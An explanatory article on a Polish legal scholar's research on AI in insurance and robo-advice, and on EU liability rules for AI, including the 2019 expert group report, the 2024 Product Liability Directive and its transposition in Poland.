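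The protection covers content that users supply, so it would be a poor defence for an insurance comparison site against a claim that the site's own software recommended the wrong policy.

### Work on AI since 2024

Tereszkiewicz's recent work on AI still mostly concerns insurance. In *Buying Insurance Online*, Infantino, Miscenic and Tereszkiewicz (2024) ask whether EU consumer law leaves people who buy insurance online more vulnerable instead of protecting them. They consider online contracts, the fairness of pricing tools, and automated underwriting, in which software decides whether to insure someone and on what terms.

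In *The Digital Vulnerability of Insurance Consumers and Personalised Pricing of Insurance Products* (2024), Tereszkiewicz, Południak-Gierz and Walczak ask whether an insurer that breaks data protection law when it sets a personalised price also commits an unfair commercial practice. If it does, the customer may gain consumer-law remedies, such as a price reduction, on top of her rights over her data. They also consider whether any breach of data protection law in a digital commercial practice should automatically count as an unfair practice. That rule would be very broad, since an insurer can break data protection law without affecting what a customer buys or pays.

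There is some evidence that pricing deserves this attention. Lehtmets reports that the Dutch financial regulator found that almost half of non-life insurers earned higher profit margins on loyal customers than on newer ones. This does not show that AI caused the difference, because insurers can raise prices for loyal customers without it.

Tereszkiewicz addresses automated advice most directly in his 2025 article with Skalski on robo-advisors, programs that recommend products without a human adviser. They follow a user from the first login to a recommendation or a referral to another provider, and ask whether EU rules help or hinder users in making their own decisions. According to The Geneva Association's summary, they found that the rules give consumers some protection but do not fully address the particular risks of automated systems. They call for clearer rules on liability, human oversight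 and how well a system can explain its recommendations. Tereszkiewicz and Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin have also edited a book on technology and European insurance law, which covers robo-advice and the EU's AI Act.

The call for clearer rules goes beyond the 2021 article, which reached most of its conclusions by interpreting the existing directive. VdA, by contrast, considers that current law generally regulates robo-advice adequately, though mainly through principles. EIOPA's position, as Lehtmets describes it, is closer to that of Tereszkiewicz and Skalski. The IDD requires distributors and their employees to have suitable knowledge and a good reputation, which an AI tool cannot have, leaving questions about liability for its advice unresolved.

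Under the 2021 argument, a licensed distributor that uses the tool is liable for a wrong recommendation. The argument is less helpful when a customer follows the advice of a chatbot run by an unlicensed company outside the EU, which Lehtmets mentions as a growing regulatory problem. The customer may then buy directly from an insurer that never profiled them and had no part in the recommendation.

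## Did he advise the European Commission on liability for AI?

The published record does not show that he did. The New Technologies Formation, a panel of outside experts, reported on liability for AI in November 2019. The annex to its report, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), lists 16 members. Tereszkiewicz is not among them, although some descriptions of him say he was a member. The two members from Poland are Marlena Jankowska-Augustyn and Piotr Machnikowski.

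His faculty profile at Jagiellonian University does not mention a Commission appointment either. The profile is old, but it includes publications from 2019 and 2020, so someone updated it after the panel's last meeting in May 2019. It also lists his board seat and his student clinic, so a Commission appointment would normally belong there too.

Neither document is conclusive. The annex might omit someone who left early, and it does not list the expert group's other half, which dealt with the existing law on defective products. The best place to look for anyone the annex leaves out is the Commission's public register of expert groups, where this group is number 3592. Without an entry there or a statement in his CV, there is no good basis for calling him a member or a Commission adviser.

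Tereszkiewicz may have been confused with Piotr Machnikowski, though this is conjecture. Both are Polish professors of private law named Piotr who work on the law of obligations. According to the European Law Institute's *Piotr Machnikowski*, Machnikowski directs the Department of Civil Law and Private International Law at the University of Wrocław, edited a book on European product liability "in the Era of New Technologies", and was a member of the Commission's expert group.

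The report's proposals would not be Commission policy even if his membership of the group were confirmed. The group was independent, and the report includes a notice that it reflects only its authors' views.

### What the expert group was for

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on liability for robots and AI. The Commission set up the expert group in March 2018 and issued a call for members. The call described two formations, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from CLEPA, the trade association of Europe's car-parts suppliers.

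The Product Liability Directive formation advised on how the EU's 1985 law on defective products applied to old and new technology. The New Technologies formation had the broader job of developing principles for changing EU and national law, according to the European Law Institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019). Its members, mostly academics, met ten times and studied self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, drones, and algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors.

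Finance is the closest of these to Tereszkiewicz's work, but the experts were instructed to make recommendations only on liability outside contract. They noted in their report that damage from AI in financial markets falls under ordinary fault-based rules. They expected courts to deal with flawed contracts under contract law, for example by asking whether the customer's consent was valid or the terms were fair. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz later examined remedies of this kind for personalised contracts, so much of his subject lay outside the panel's remit.

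### What the 2019 report proposed

The best-known proposal is strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever operates technology that puts the public at increased risk. The experts gave the example of AI-driven robots in public spaces.

Suppose a supermarket's delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. Under a fault rule, she has to show that somebody was careless, and the supermarket may have done everything right. The proposal would require her to show only that the robot caused her injury. If another company continuously runs the robot's navigation system, the supermarket is the "frontend" operator and the navigation company is the "backend" operator. The one with more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

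For less dangerous technology, the experts would keep fault liability but expect users to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. They also thought that a firm using autonomous software in place of a human helper should be as accountable for harm the software causes as if the helper had caused it. This resembles Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz's argument that an insurance distributor should answer for its software's bad recommendations. However, their argument has a different legal basis, the distributor's duties to its customer, and the resemblance is not evidence that Tereszkiewicz influenced the report.

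Producers would be liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control the product's updates. If a faulty update disabled a robot's brakes, the manufacturer would be liable even if it proved that the robot worked properly when it left the factory.

The experts also wanted producers to build in logging where proportionate. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped her prove, unless the defendant disproved it. An operator that had to pay because of a missing log could recover the money from the producer that failed to build in logging.

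A similar rule would help an insurance customer who has no screenshot of what a website recommended, but the experts were not writing rules for contractual claims.

Finally, they saw no need to give machines legal personality, because existing people and companies could be held responsible for the harm. A robot with legal personality could be sued in its own name, but that would do little for the pedestrian unless the robot also had money or insurance.

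*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly assessment of the report, objects that the experts relied mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing the substantive rules, and left the relationship between product liability and other special regimes unclear. It also criticises their outright rejection of legal personality for machines. The first objection seems the most serious for victims with small claims, because a presumption helps only those who go to court, and a person who has lost 500 złoty may never sue.

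### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The EU replaced its 1985 rules with Directive 2024/2853, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) published in November 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Several of the panel's ideas appear in the new law. Software counts as a product, and a producer can be liable for a defect that arises while it still controls the product, including through an update. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But the directive does not make operators strictly liable. The pedestrian could claim from the robot's manufacturer if the robot was defective, but not from the supermarket merely because it used the robot.

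A company that sells another firm's product under its own name counts as a producer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this includes businesses that put their brand on an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user.

Rzeczpospolita's *Oprogramowanie stanie się w polskim prawie takim samym produktem* (2026) describes when an online marketplace could be liable under the Polish bill. The injured person must be unable to identify a responsible company in the EU, and the marketplace must have failed to name one within a month of being asked. An average consumer must also have been able to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. The Digital Services Act uses much the same test.

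Article 6 of the directive limits the kinds of damage that can give rise to a claim:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

Once one of these has happened, the victim can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost while a broken wrist heals. A financial loss on its own is not enough, since the directive's preamble lists "pure economic loss" among the kinds of damage that do not trigger liability.

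### Is the directive in force in Poland?

The latest reports, such as Rzeczpospolita's *Biegły oceni, czy korzystanie z AI doprowadziło do depresji* (2026) from 5 October, still describe the Polish legislation as a bill. DLA Piper's *Product regulation and compliance update series* (2026) says the bill was published on 27 May and is planned to take effect on 9 December. But Bankier.pl's *Odszkodowanie za wadliwe oprogramowanie i AI. Resort sprawiedliwości zmienia przepisy* (2026) reported on 12 September that the bill had only just gone out for consultation.

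That timetable left little time for the government to finish the consultation and for parliament to pass the law, so a delay seemed likely. The law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive*, listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve, including Poland, that had draft legislation.

A delay would affect people with claims, because an injured person generally cannot use a directive directly against a private company. Polish courts would have to apply the old provisions, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as possible. The bill also keeps the old provisions for products that reached the market before the new law takes effect. Someone injured in 2028 by a robot sold in 2025 would therefore normally have to claim under the old rules.

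### Injury versus lost money

Product liability covers little of what Tereszkiewicz writes about. The customers he writes about mostly lose money because a loan or an insurance policy did not suit them, while the directive deals with injury and damage to property or data. This comparison is an inference from the directive and his publications and should not be attributed to him.

The website that recommended the wrong policy to the skier caused her a purely financial loss, because its software's mistake left her without insurance for the medical bill when she fell and broke her leg. If faulty software in an electronic ski binding had caused the fracture, she could have claimed the same medical costs from the manufacturer under the new rules, because the software would have caused an injury.

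She would also struggle to show that the recommendation tool was defective in the necessary sense. The Polish government's *Uzasadnienie*, its statement of reasons for the bill, explains why Polish law uses the term "dangerous product" where the directive has "defective product". A defect in Polish contract law includes a failure to do what the buyer expected, but in product liability it means a lack of safety, so a useless product is not necessarily defective.

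There is an exception for products meant to prevent the kinds of harm that the law covers. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound during a fire can be defective for that reason alone. The exception doesn't cover an insurance tool, which is meant to protect the customer from a bill and cannot prevent a broken leg.

The boundary is less clear for psychological harm, which the directive covers if it is medically recognised. Someone who develops a depressive illness after losing her savings on a program's advice could claim for the illness, but she would have to prove that the program was unsafe and that it caused the illness. The lawyers whom Rzeczpospolita consulted about harm from AI programs expect such proof to be difficult. If she succeeded, she would be compensated for the illness and its consequences, but probably not for the lost savings.

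The same limit affects people who let AI agents handle their money. ActuIA points out that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, and that the directive does not cover lost money. These customers have to seek compensation under their contracts, financial regulation or ordinary fault-based liability. Tereszkiewicz's work on advice and personalisation is more useful here than product liability, though his detailed argument about software covers only consumer insurance.

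### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once a claimant had established the defendant's fault, courts could also have presumed that it caused what the system did or failed to do.

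This proposal could have covered some financial losses, because national law would have determined which kinds of damage could be compensated. It did not cover contractual claims, but the skier might have tried to use it against the company that made the recommendation tool, with which she had no contract. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement.

The argument resumed in October 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of deciding which company in a long supply chain should be responsible. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is liable for harm during testing, before a system is on sale. Product liability fits such cases badly because it generally applies only once the producer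 has put the product on the market or into use.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president are split over whether to bring the rules back. A Green MEP remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house. This is a good argument for making technology companies pay for the harm they cause, but an exploding charger is already a standard product liability case. The harder cases involve a program that works safely and still costs somebody money. A revived 2022 proposal would help insurance customers only in claims outside contract, unless lawmakers widened its scope.
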